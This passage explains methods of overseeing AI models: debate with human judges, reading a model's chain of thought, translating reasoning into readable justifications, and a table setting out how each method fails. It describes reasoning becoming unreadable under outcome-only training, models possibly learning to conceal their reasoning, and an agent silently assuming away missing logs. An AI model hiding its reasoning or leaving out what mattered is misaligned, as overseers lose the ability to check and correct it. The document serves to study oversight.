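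People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a series of experiments with 507 people and many models, in which judges decided questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value for this result is 1.0, so the experiment gives no statistical support for the claim.

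### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check this text for mistakes and signs that the model is pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent that investigated the outage had written "the logs before 3:10 are missing, so I'll assume nothing happened", a shop owner who read it would know to look into the period before 3:10, even if the final report didn't mention the missing logs.

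Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning works only if the text is readable and contains what actually led to the answer. Kirchner and colleagues showed how readability can disappear when they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school problems. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People had the most trouble with solutions to problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones most in need of checking. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well people or programs can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

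Developers could train models to write more readable reasoning, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this might make the models less capable and teach them to conceal what they are doing. They suggest leaving the reasoning as it is and training a second model to turn it into a readable justification, as Kim and Lee later did.

Such a justification can help people check an answer, but it doesn't tell them how the model reached it. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, even if its reasoning is completely different. How the model reached its answer doesn't matter for a lemma, because a proof can be checked however it was found, but it could matter a great deal for the hospital's plan. If the agent had considered the shared switch and dismissed it, the board would want to know, and a well-written case for the plan might leave that out.

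The table compares these methods with formal proof.

| Method | What is checked | Who checks | What the person must understand | How failure shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step from the axioms to the statement | The kernel and independent checkers | The statement, definitions and assumptions | The kernel rejects a faulty proof, but a misstated theorem passes unnoticed |
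| Guarantee relative to a world model | Whether the system meets its specification in the model | A verifier | The specification and the world model | Something happens that the model excluded, possibly an accident |
| Training for checkable solutions | A written solution | A small model in training, then a person | The steps of the solution | A wrong solution convinces the checker, which nobody notices unless they know the answer |
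| Debate | The points in dispute | A person or a weaker model | Those points, well enough to verify them | The judge sides with the wrong debater, which also goes unnoticed unless someone knows the answer |
| Reading a model's reasoning | The text written before the answer | A person or another model | The text, and what would be a warning sign in it | The text becomes unreadable, or stays readable but leaves out what mattered |

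The researchers in these experiments already knew the answers to the school problems, the puzzles and the questions about discoveries, so they could measure how often checkers and judges went wrong. The hospital has no such answer for its plan. If the board used a debate to decide, it could estimate the judge's reliability only from questions with known answers, and it would have to assume that the judge is about as reliable on questions nobody can yet answer.
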